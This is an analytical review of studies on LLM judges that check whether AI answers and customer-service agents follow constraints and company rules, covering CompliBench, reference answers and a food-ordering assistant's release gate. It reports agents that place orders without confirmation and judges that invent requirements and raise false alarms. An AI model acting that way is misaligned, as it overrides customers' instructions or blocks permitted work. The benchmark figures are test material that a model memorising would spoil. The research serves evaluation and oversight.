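When Krumdick and colleagues supplied references with deliberate errors, judges rejected many correct answers. A random, unrelated reference didn't have this effect, presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a faulty reference. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. GPT-4o identified the mistake and accepted the correct response, although the prompt described the reference as always right.

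References written by GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones once people had confirmed that they were correct, so Krumdick and colleagues recommend that someone check every reference. They also found that judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. This difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written, and a human reference reduced it.

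### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Judges may also need to be told what to do with a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges and references written by GPT-4o. The main prompt tells the judge to check every requirement in the instruction, verify facts against the reference, and discourage content that goes beyond it. A second prompt only asks which response is more similar to the reference.

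The table gives the average percentage of pairs in which the judges chose the same response as people.

| Prompt | LLMBar adversarial | HREF | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar's prompt, no reference | 61.7 | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| LLMBar's prompt, with reference | 66.3 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| New prompt, no reference | 67.8 | 75.4 | 73.7 |
| Choose the more similar response | 74.1 | 80.4 | 77.7 |
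| New prompt, with reference | 74.9 | 82.7 | 79.1 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.8 points is the best prompt's improvement over LLMBar's prompt. Of those points, 5.4 come from adding the reference, with guidance on using it, to the new prompt, and the rest come from other changes in wording. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, GPT-4o's references were no better than the judges' own when both used LLMBar's prompt (66.3% against 66.7%), and the larger gains came from better guidance.

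Weaker judges benefited most from the reference. Average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 69.6% for Mistral-7B, but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference. On the adversarial pairs, human-edited references improved every frontier judge that Shi and colleagues tested, so stronger judges can still benefit from better references.

They also used references in training. DeepSeek-V3 answered 60,000 instructions for about $40. Two small models first learned to imitate these answers. Each model then generated and judged five new responses per instruction, and the researchers trained it to prefer its best response to its worst. The scores below are from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in that order.

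| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 / 42.2 | 48.8 / 56.5 |
| Then ROUGE similarity | 56.4 / 52.1 | 50.9 / 67.4 |
| Then judging without a reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 65.1 / 71.8 |
| Then judging with a reference | 73.1 / 58.7 | 70.0 / 74.1 |

Judging with a reference answer improved all four scores compared with judging without one, and the LLM judge was a much better source of feedback than word overlap. But both benchmarks measure general quality, so a model could improve on them and still break as many word limits as before.

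### From correct answers to constraints

The LLMBar result is evidence that references help judges assess compliance, but only for one kind of violation, where the response answers a different request. Most of LLMBar's wrong answers are of this kind, so a judge can often rule them out without identifying any constraint. That would explain why choosing the response more similar to the reference worked nearly as well as the best prompt.

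A response that breaks one constraint may match the reference in nearly every other way. The reference also doesn't show which of its features the user required. For instance, a judge can't tell from two sentences that happen to lack the letter "e" that the letter was banned. The reference for the lunch invitation has one sentence, begins with "Please" and leaves out Maria's name. The user required the single sentence and the omission of the name, but the writer chose to begin with "Please".

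References are probably more useful for checking required content than for checking format. One HREF instruction asks for a numbered list of tick sizes, based on a text that gives three. A complete reference makes it easy to see that a response has left one out. But if the reference is numbered, the judge still has to check the instruction to learn whether the user asked for numbering.

This distinction fits the results on LLMBar's harder sets. Criteria and a reference answer it wrote itself helped GPT-4 far more with base-9 addition than with requirements about words and letters, although those tests don't separate the effect of the reference from that of the criteria.

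Valid answers can also differ from the reference. Two good lists of what to look for when buying a car could have few points in common. Penalising content that the reference lacks, as the best prompt from Shi and colleagues does, could wrongly mark down valid answers. In HREF, no judge gained more than 0.1 points on brainstorming, and the two Llama models got worse.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that under examination law an answer may legitimately differ from the reference, and the grader must apply a stated standard and justify the result. The review reports that task-specific rubrics do more than anything else to align automatic grades with human ones.

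Judges can also be too strict about completeness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people assessed GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers. Going by the published percentages, an LLM judge rejected about 97% of the answers that people considered wrong, but also 15% of those they accepted. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific. This strictness need not come from a reference answer, but matching answers closely against one could encourage it.

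None of these studies reports violation recall for explicit constraints. HREF measures agreement with human preferences, and Shi and colleagues measure accuracy at choosing between two responses. Zheng and colleagues come closer by counting the wrong answers that judges accept, and Krumdick and colleagues report how often judges accept incorrect answers and reject correct ones. But a correct answer can break a word limit, so neither measure covers compliance with explicit constraints.

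A direct test could use a benchmark with labels for each constraint, such as MCJudgeBench. Judges would assess the same answers with and without a compliant reference, and researchers would count missed violations and false alarms. The researchers could also supply references that break one constraint. A judge might then accept the same violation in the answer, much as the judges in *No Free Labels* rejected correct answers because the reference was wrong.

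## Company rules in long conversations in CompliBench

A company can't write a rubric or a reference answer for every conversation its chatbot has with a customer, so it writes one set of rules, and a reviewer has to work out which rule applies to each reply. Missed violations can be expensive. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot mistakenly offered.

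*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether LLM judges can review long conversations for violations of company rules. The benchmark has 318 simulated conversations between a customer and a service agent: 85 for an airline, 111 in healthcare and 122 in insurance. The average conversation has about 17 turns and 3.7 violations. The judge receives the company's rules and the whole conversation. For each of the agent's replies, it must identify the rule that applies and whether the reply breaks it.

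### Three kinds of rule

The rules come in three kinds:

- universal rules, which apply throughout, such as always showing empathy
- workflow rules, which set out the steps for a task, such as booking a flight
- condition rules, which require an action if something happens, such as transferring customers who ask for a human agent

Yang and colleagues started from real companies' rules, anonymised them, and had an LLM write more workflows and condition rules. They used other LLM calls to look for overlaps and contradictions. Each conversation uses all the universal rules for its domain, one workflow and some of the condition rules.

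### How a hidden change produces a labelled violation

An LLM plays the agent, and the researchers secretly replace 30% of its workflow rules with altered versions. Half the time, they also replace one condition rule. The judge gets the original rules, so an agent that follows its altered rules violates the original ones.

The altered rule has to be incompatible with the original. For example, if the original rule is to offer at most three options, the altered rule could tell the agent to offer five, but not two, because offering two still complies with the original. The change must also produce a visible difference in the text, such as a different question or a missing request, and not just a difference in style.

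CompliBench labels each reply automatically. Before the agent replies, another model selects the rule that applies at that point, and the agent writes its reply to follow that rule. The reply is labeled a violation if the selected rule is an altered one, and compliant otherwise. LLM judges then check that the reply follows its assigned rule, and the agent rewrites it if it doesn't. A human expert reviewed 100 airline replies and agreed with the checking judge on 95.

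Yang and colleagues never alter the universal rules, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge would notice an agent that follows every step but shows no empathy.

### Three scores

The score for compliant replies is the share for which the judge identifies the right rule and marks it as followed. The score for violations is the share that the judge flags, even if it identifies the wrong rule, so it equals violation recall. The conversation score is the share of conversations in which the judge gets both the rule and the verdict right for every reply.

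Each cell below gives percentages for healthcare, insurance and airline, in that order.

| Judge | Compliant replies | Violations | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 / 83 / 84 | 57 / 55 / 51 | 18 / 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5 | 93 / 92 / 92 | 78 / 84 / 81 | 28 / 30 / 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 / 86 / 78 | 90 / 89 / 82 | 39 / 29 / 21 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 92 / 92 / 88 | 95 / 95 / 91 | 57 / 51 / 49 |
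| Kimi-K2.5 | 79 / 79 / 73 | 89 / 93 / 87 | 23 / 18 / 26 |
| GLM-5 | 86 / 85 / 79 | 88 / 92 / 86 | 33 / 31 / 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49 / 49 / 44 | 26 / 32 / 28 | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 87 / 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 / 89 | 46 / 39 / 51 |

In healthcare, GPT-4o caught 57.0% of the violations, GPT-5 77.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 90.4% and Gemini-3-Pro 94.8%. But none of the 15 general models got more than 57.1% of conversations entirely right in any domain.

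In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) found 306 conversations in CompliBench's public release instead of 318. The published percentages fit that smaller number, and they also fit a total of 2,713 agent replies, 830 of which are violations. These totals give about nine agent replies per conversation, so the 17 turns must include the customer's messages. They also give about 2.7 violations per conversation instead of 3.7, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

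By the same arithmetic, an average healthcare conversation has about six compliant replies and three violations. If Gemini-3-Pro's errors were independent, it would judge all nine replies correctly about 53% of the time, which is close to its actual score. The conversation score is also stricter than many companies need, since a judge fails if it correctly flags a violation but names the wrong rule.

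### Whether missed violations are the main problem

Yang and colleagues conclude that detecting violations is the main bottleneck for most models. Nine of the 15 general models do score lower on violations than on compliant replies in all three domains, but all nine are OpenAI or Qwen models, and several are small or old. Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 score lower on compliant replies in every domain. The conclusion does not hold for the best judge in the table, although it does for GPT-5.

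The two scores are also hard to compare because a judge has to name the right rule to get credit on a compliant reply but not on a violation, and because compliant replies are more than twice as common. Based on the reply counts above, GPT-5 would make about 150 errors on compliant replies and miss about 160 violations in one run through the benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro would make about 170 such errors and miss about 50 violations, and Sonnet would make about 290 and miss about 100.

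A judge can make an error on a compliant reply without raising a false alarm, by passing the reply but naming the wrong rule. The paper doesn't give false-alarm rates for the general models. A company choosing between GPT-5 and Sonnet can see that Sonnet catches more violations in healthcare, but not how many compliant replies it would wrongly flag.

### Matching a reply to the wrong rule

Yang and colleagues read 256 of GPT-5's errors on violations and 208 of its errors on compliant replies. GPT-5 would make fewer than 256 errors on violations in a single run, so the sample presumably covers several runs and may include some replies more than once.

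In 180 of the 256 errors on violations (70.3%), GPT-5 matched the reply to the wrong rule. The published example of this mistake involves a compliant reply. A customer has asked for a human agent, and the chatbot says a polite goodbye after starting the transfer. The rule that applies is to end the call politely, but GPT-5 chose the rule about transferring customers. It still correctly judged that the reply complied.

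The same mistake can hide a violation. Suppose the rules require the agent to ask for a policy number at the start and a phone number near the end, but an altered rule makes it ask for the phone number at the start instead. A judge that matches this reply to the later step will find nothing wrong, and may not notice that the agent never asked for the policy number.

Anichkov and colleagues use a judge that assesses answers against clauses from professional codes of ethics. To confirm that the judge applies the clause it is shown, they replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code, and 91.3% of its violation verdicts changed to "no violation". Developers want a judge to apply the clause it is shown, but such a judge will pass most violations if it is shown the wrong one.

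One remedy is to ask the judge about each rule separately, much like narrowing the judge's context in LIFT. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o label their training conversations this way because, they say, general models judge best one rule at a time. But with 14 rules and nine replies, this takes 126 questions per conversation. Even if the judge wrongly reported a violation on only 2% of them, that would be an average of two or three false alarms per conversation.

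In another 41 of the errors on violations (16%), GPT-5 accepted an action similar to the required one. Under one airline rule, if a caller reports a damaged mobility aid and wants compensation, the agent must transfer them to "a human agent or claims workflow". A customer reported a damaged wheelchair, and the chatbot itself took down the details of the claim. GPT-5 accepted this as starting a claims workflow. The conversation is labeled a violation because no transfer took place. GPT-5's reading is defensible, though, since the rule allows a claims workflow instead of a human agent.

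In 33 cases (13%), almost all in healthcare, GPT-5 missed evidence such as a missing action. For instance, the agent was supposed to ask the customer to upload a document but never did, and GPT-5 still passed the reply.

### Requirements that the judge invented

Matching to the wrong rule was also the most common error on compliant replies, at 57.2%. Most of the others made GPT-5 too strict.

In one insurance conversation, a rule required the agent to read back the customer's request with the exact timeframe. The customer had asked for a document for "this year's policy term", and the agent repeated those words. GPT-5 flagged the reply because it didn't give calendar dates, which the rule doesn't mention. In another, a customer wanted to cancel a policy "effective today", and the agent recorded 15 June 2024. GPT-5 judged the date arbitrary, although it was that day's date in the conversation.

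Some of the alleged overstrictness is debatable. Under one rule, the agent must suggest five troubleshooting steps, such as clearing the browser's cache. The customer asked whether they could correct a mistake in a form, and the agent answered without listing the steps. GPT-5 flagged the omission. The reply is labelled compliant, and browser tips would hardly have helped, but the agent did leave out the required steps.

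An earlier hidden rule change can also make a later label questionable. In one healthcare conversation, an altered rule led the agent to say it would send all upload links through the current call. The agent later repeated this at a step where the original rule was to use the customer's chosen contact channel. The later reply is labelled compliant because the rule for that step had not been altered. GPT-5 flagged the reply, and Yang and colleagues blame GPT-5 for ignoring what the agent had established earlier. But GPT-5 had seen only the original rules, and none of them let the agent choose the channel for the customer.

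Other compliance checks have produced many more false alarms than misses. In *PROBE* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, two annotators and an LLM judge assessed 207 cases against written policies. The annotators found violations in 20% of the cases, while the judge flagged 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), an LLM correctly marked 11 of 13 known exceptions to a lender's policy and found others that had not been marked before, but it also tended to flag too much.

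### Violations chosen because a judge had missed them

CompliBench's violations are harder to catch than typical ones because Yang and colleagues selected them for difficulty. For each altered rule, the agent rewrote a reply in an existing conversation. One LLM judge checked that the agent's behaviour had changed, and another compared the new reply with the original rule. The researchers kept the altered rule only if the second judge did not detect a violation. If no alteration passed, an LLM revised the alterations using the judges' feedback, for up to three rounds.

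Ordinary customer conversations haven't gone through this filter, so judges would probably catch a larger share of similar violations there. But other features of the benchmark make its violations easier to catch. Like SEQUOR's, they are deliberate, and they are also visible in the text and incompatible with the original rule. Gemini-3-Pro caught 91% to 95% of them, compared with an estimated 60% of the accidental violations in IF-RewardBench. Real calls can also be much longer. *INSURE-Dial*, by Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, annotates 50 calls with insurance representatives, which average 71 turns.

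The filter may also let in wrong labels. If an altered rule doesn't make the agent break the original, the second judge will correctly report no violation, and the alteration will pass. A human expert reviewed 100 rewritten replies and agreed with that judge on 84, which Yang and colleagues present as a sign of reliability. But if an alteration passed the filter, an expert who agreed with the judge also saw no violation. The paper doesn't report those cases separately. Still, Gemini-3-Pro flagged over 90% of the labelled violations and judged about 91% of the compliant replies correctly, so most labels are probably correct.

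### Reward models and a small specialist judge

Yang and colleagues also tested nine reward models, including some that write out a verdict, on a simpler version of the task: classifying each reply as compliant or not, without identifying the rule. Most were heavily biased towards one answer. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B passed at least 95% of compliant replies in every domain but caught only 35% to 47% of violations. A small InternLM model caught 90% to 96% of violations but passed only 14% to 25% of compliant replies.

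For the four reward models that give only a number, the researchers counted a positive score as compliant and a negative one as a violation. Reward models usually learn which of two responses should score higher, so zero may not be a meaningful cutoff, and a different one might have produced a better balance. But the five that write verdicts weren't much better. In healthcare, the nine models' balanced accuracy ranged from 52% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

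Training on the task itself worked far better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct labels for 1,400 airline examples from their pipeline and had it write out reasoning that led to those labels. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to reproduce this reasoning. In healthcare, which was not in the training data, Qwen3-8B's violation recall rose from 26.0% to 88.7%, and the share of conversations it got entirely right rose from 1.8% to 45.7%.

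The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5 on both violations and whole conversations in all three domains. Gemini-3-Pro caught more violations than the fine-tuned model in every domain and got more whole conversations right in healthcare and insurance. The fine-tuned model beat Gemini-3-Pro only on whole conversations in the airline domain, by 51.5% to 49.1%, although the paper's summary says that it "outperforms leading LLMs".

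Its training and test conversations also came from the same pipeline, so it could learn how that pipeline assigns rules to replies, for example that a goodbye after a transfer belongs to the closing step. The general models had no such examples. The healthcare and insurance results show that the training carries over to new industries, but they don't show whether it carries over to violations produced in another way.

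Results for similar judges suggest that it may not carry over well. Hoover and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge, DynaGuard-8B, to check conversations against a company's rules. Its F1 on their 543 test cases was 73.1, compared with 60.7 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested DynaGuard-8B on a new dataset that mainly covers tool-using AI agents. Its accuracy fell from 80.1% on the original test to 64.1% on the new one.

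The fall came entirely from false alarms. DynaGuard-8B caught slightly more violations on the new dataset (73% against 69%), but judging from the published precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 45% of compliant cases, up from 9%. A judge that Feng and colleagues trained on their own data also did worse on the other dataset, with 89.3% accuracy on their test and 71.8% on DynaGuard's. A company that fine-tunes a judge on simulated conversations should therefore measure the judge's false alarms on real conversations before relying on it.

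## A judge in daily use at a food-ordering assistant

Companies seldom publish how many faults their LLM judges miss once a product is running. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this for an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The study compared the assistant's automatic checks with a full human review of the same conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the release gate flagged none of the conversations. We can learn little about the judge from that result, because the gate never used the judge's scores.

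### The assistant and its two checks

The assistant serves a coffee brand in Singapore whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two. It searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions about products and applies dietary requirements. It is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it.

A program generated the reviewed conversations, so none came from real customers. For each one, it chose a scenario (such as a large group order or a cancellation), a language, a type of customer account and a length of five to nine customer messages.

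An LLM judge then passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. It gave a reason for each verdict and could note a suspected bug. If a conversation failed on any of the three, the system recorded the case in a ledger, and cases that recurred became regression tests.

The release gate was a separate check that failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. A conversation could therefore fail all three of the judge's criteria and still pass the gate.

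For the human review, an analyst read every message and the assistant's tool calls, which are the requests it sends to other software, for example to add a drink to the cart. The analyst recorded a pattern only when the same fault recurred across several conversations, scenarios or languages.

### Three batches that measure different things

| Conversations | Confirmed by the review | Surfaced automatically |
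|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 patterns (22%) |
| 166–265 | 23 defects and 7 new patterns | 0 of 100 conversations |
| 1–160 of a new set, after repairs to the assistant | 85 issues and 14 new patterns | No recall figure |

With only nine patterns, the 95% confidence interval for the 22% runs from 6% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues also give a running estimate of about 18% across batches, but don't report the counts behind it.

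They attribute the two captured patterns to the gate. But judging by the numbering, the first batch is just the first 31 conversations of the second batch, in which the gate flagged nothing. The two patterns therefore probably came from the judge's ledger. If so, the 22% describes the judge's recorded scores and the 0% describes the gate.

It is also unclear how many of the 23 defects the judge missed. The paper says that human review confirmed them "in the ledger", where the system records cases the judge has marked as failures. The judge may therefore have flagged some of them before the gate passed the conversations anyway.

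In the third batch, one reviewer per scenario raised suspected issues and a second tried to refute them. The paper calls this a "human-in-the-loop" review and says the second reviewer was "prompted" to refute each finding, so models may have done some of the reviewing. The reviewers confirmed 85 of the 147 issues and explicitly refuted 22. Several of the new patterns were old faults that had returned after being fixed.

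### What the judge noticed

In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 (57%). A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as describing problems with the confirmation step or the cart. The judge had failed 113 of the 114 conversations with these notes on brand voice, but the gate passed all 220.

In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, each time because the assistant had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the assistant replied and the judge noted a quality problem.

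Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defect and the system then discards the observation. The logs directly show the system discarding observations, but the claim that the judge often detects the defect depends on the notes being right, and the paper doesn't compare them with human labels.

A separate check gives some reason to doubt the judge's notes. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. If the 220 conversations had defects at the same rate, about 44 would be defective, and at least 80 of the judge's 125 notes would be false alarms.

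This estimate could make the judge look worse than it is. The samples may differ, and the annotators clearly overlooked some defects, since Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of the annotators' eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. But the judge in *PROBE* also flagged far more cases than people did. The judge at the food-ordering assistant may have caught more defects than the headline figures suggest while also raising many false alarms.

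### One order that was not confirmed properly

In one test conversation, the customer asks for the contents and total of the cart, then writes "anything change? if it's all good, confirm the order." Zhang and colleagues publish the customer's messages but not the assistant's replies. They describe two ways this kind of exchange went wrong. At first, the assistant could place an order without a clear confirmation. After the developers fixed this, it could fail to place an order the customer had clearly confirmed.

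In the second fault, the assistant proposes an order by reading out the cart and the total. The customer accepts, provided nothing has changed. The assistant replies, perhaps politely and in good English, but doesn't place the order.

The last reply may look fine on its own. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the customer's last message with the earlier proposal, check that the cart hasn't changed, and look for an order in the tool calls.

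The judge had no criterion for confirmations, and it filed these cases under brand voice. A developer sorting the ledger by category would therefore look for a problem with tone. The gate would pass the conversation after checking that the assistant had replied and broken no hard-coded rule.

Zhang and colleagues blame the missing criterion for the wrong label. That is probably part of the explanation, but failing to place a confirmed order could reasonably count as a failure of intent. The judge had a criterion for intent and used that label for 28 of the 74 entries in its ledger.

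### Faults in one turn and faults across turns

Zhang and colleagues rate how well the judge catches different kinds of fault:

| Fault | What the reviewer must compare | How often caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic ("~17% of orders") | One reply | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| Invented price or total | One reply and the cart data | Low |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
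| Order placed without confirmation, or blocked after it | Several turns | Very low |
| Assistant stuck in a handover to staff after the customer says "nevermind" | Whole conversation | Almost never |
| "Confirm my order" no longer matched to the right proposal | Whole conversation | Almost never |

The order of the ratings is plausible. A reply in Vietnamese during an English conversation is wrong whatever came before it, whereas an extra latte in the cart is wrong only if the customer didn't ask for one. But the ratings are qualitative, with no counts for each kind of fault, and they seem to describe only the faults the system surfaced. Otherwise, "very low" for the confirmation step would be hard to reconcile with 105 notes about guardrails, most of which concern that step.

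The paper's explanation for the missed faults has a similar problem. It says the judge scores only the final response and so can't detect relations between turns. But elsewhere it says the judge scores the transcript, and a judge given only final responses could hardly have written so many notes about the cart and the confirmation step. The judge may have had the earlier turns but used them unreliably, or it may have lacked the tool calls needed to identify the faults.

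In the conference talk *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, Fox (2026), a doctor who works for the evaluation company Composo, describes a similar fault in medical notes. His example is a note that lists amoxicillin as the treatment, although the decision had been to hold off for now. Because the drug appears in the conversation, a checker that looks for matching content could pass the note. Fox reports that one in five notes passed by his own automated checker still contained a serious error, often an omission. That figure is the share of approved notes that were bad, not the share of bad notes that the checker missed, and the talk doesn't describe how the errors were established.

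### Which faults broke an instruction

The 22% and 0% cover defects of every kind, so neither figure is violation recall in the sense of broken instructions. The review of the three batches established 30 patterns in total:

- 8 concerned state, such as the cart, quantities or what "it" refers to
- 8 concerned knowledge and tools
- 7 concerned brand voice
- 3 concerned guardrails, such as the confirmation step and the customer's budget
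- 2 concerned recovery, such as the stuck handover
- 2 concerned safety, namely allergens and items out of stock

The guardrail patterns are the clearest violations. Placing an order without confirmation breaks the developer's rule, and not placing it after a clear confirmation disobeys the customer's instruction. Replying in the wrong language probably breaks a rule too. A cart with an item nobody ordered doesn't match the customer's request, although the assistant may have failed to keep track of the cart.

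An invented price or statistic, however, is a factual error, and recommending an out-of-stock drink usually is too. A judge that catches all of these errors could still miss every broken instruction.

The allergy scenario is harder to classify. The customer realises halfway through that they are allergic to dairy, then tells the assistant to "go ahead and confirm anyway". Zhang and colleagues expect the assistant to check the cart for dairy before it confirms. An assistant that just places the order is careless more than disobedient, because it has followed the customer's most recent instruction.

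The paper doesn't sort its patterns by whether they broke an instruction, and without that, nobody can calculate a separate recall for compliance.

### What a silent gate says about quality

A company might hope to correct a gate's reported defect rate for the defects it misses, using the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If the gate flags 10% of conversations, catches 20% of the defective ones and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 10% divided by 20%, or 50%. If it also flags 5% of sound conversations, the estimate falls to about 33%.

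The general formula for the true defect rate is (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate). For a gate that catches no quality defects and raises no false alarms, this becomes zero divided by zero. The gate would report 0% however many conversations were defective.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that gates that do flag something could undercount defects by a factor of three to six. They rightly call this estimate illustrative, because they calculated recall over patterns, while the formula requires a share of conversations or turns, and they did not measure false alarms.

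### Repairs that nobody has tested on this judge

Zhang and colleagues propose two repairs but leave both to future work. One is to show the judge how the cart, the open proposal and any declared allergies change between turns, or let it look up the cart with the assistant's tools. The other is to add criteria for state, guardrails, recovery and safety, and let a failure on any of them block the release. They predict that new criteria alone would mostly correct the labels, and that catching more faults across turns would require the extra state information.

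*Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers indirect evidence that naming the rule can do more than this. Two models each audited 60 pairs of cases. Naming the relevant rule raised recall of the target violation from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. A general instruction to deliberate produced a clear gain only for GLM-5, and a majority vote over three answers helped only DeepSeek. The study doesn't report precision for these tests, so some of the gain could have come with more false alarms.

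False alarms would matter a great deal at the food-ordering assistant. If every suspected-bug note blocked a release, the gate would have failed 57% of the 220 conversations instead of none. Code could check some things more reliably, such as whether an order appears in the tool calls after a confirmation. *PROBE* used this approach when it re-scored its results with fixed checks for all 20 of its policies.

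*Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes a comparable ordering assistant whose judge scores about 2,000 sessions a day. The judge assesses each criterion separately, including whether recommended restaurants meet the customer's explicit limits on budget, delivery time and diet. For each criterion, a program extracts the relevant part of the conversation and the tool calls. In simulated tests, a checklist can also require, for example, that a shopping list for vegetarian tacos cost no more than $60.

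DoorDash tunes the judge's prompt to agree with human labels but publishes no recall figure. Xu and colleagues report that a "real share" of flagged failures turn out to be faults in the evaluation system, usually a false alarm by the judge or missing evidence.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate with several independent parts at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service. A simulation checks whether a refund or cancellation was carried out, regardless of what the customer-service agent claims. Inspectors that run on an outside language model then examine the conversations. A new version must score at least as well as the old one overall, hold up in a live comparison and get a person's approval.

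The two automatic checks can disagree. After its initial training, Keeta's own model completed many more simulated cases than the untrained version, but inspection confirmed more failures. After five more rounds of training, the rate of bad cases found by inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This rate excludes any failures that the inspection missed.

### How complete the human review is

Zhang and colleagues studied one product, one brand and one judge model that they don't name. The result for the 100-conversation batch depends on a single analyst. They chose scenarios with many faults that span several turns, and they expect the gate to do better on ordinary traffic, where more faults would be visible in one reply. But a gate that doesn't use quality scores would miss most of those faults too, so the expectation makes more sense for the judge than for the gate.

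No other deployment seems to have published its judge's recall against an equally exhaustive human review, but two studies come close. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters. Both judges recorded far fewer safety events than the raters did, and fewer turns in which the agent recovered from a problem. The study compared totals for each measure, so it doesn't show which events the judges missed. The raters also disagreed with one another about recovery turns, so the gap is more convincing for safety events.

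In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), auditors check both the judge and the ordinary human reviewers. On one product, the reviewers' recall of gaps in the agent's knowledge had fallen to 24%, then recovered to 81% after an investigation. On another, their recall of a different class of failure rose from 58% to 80%. The low figures come from periods when the review process had broken down, so they aren't typical of human performance. But a company that measured its judge against the reviewers during those periods would have counted many of the judge's correct flags as false alarms.
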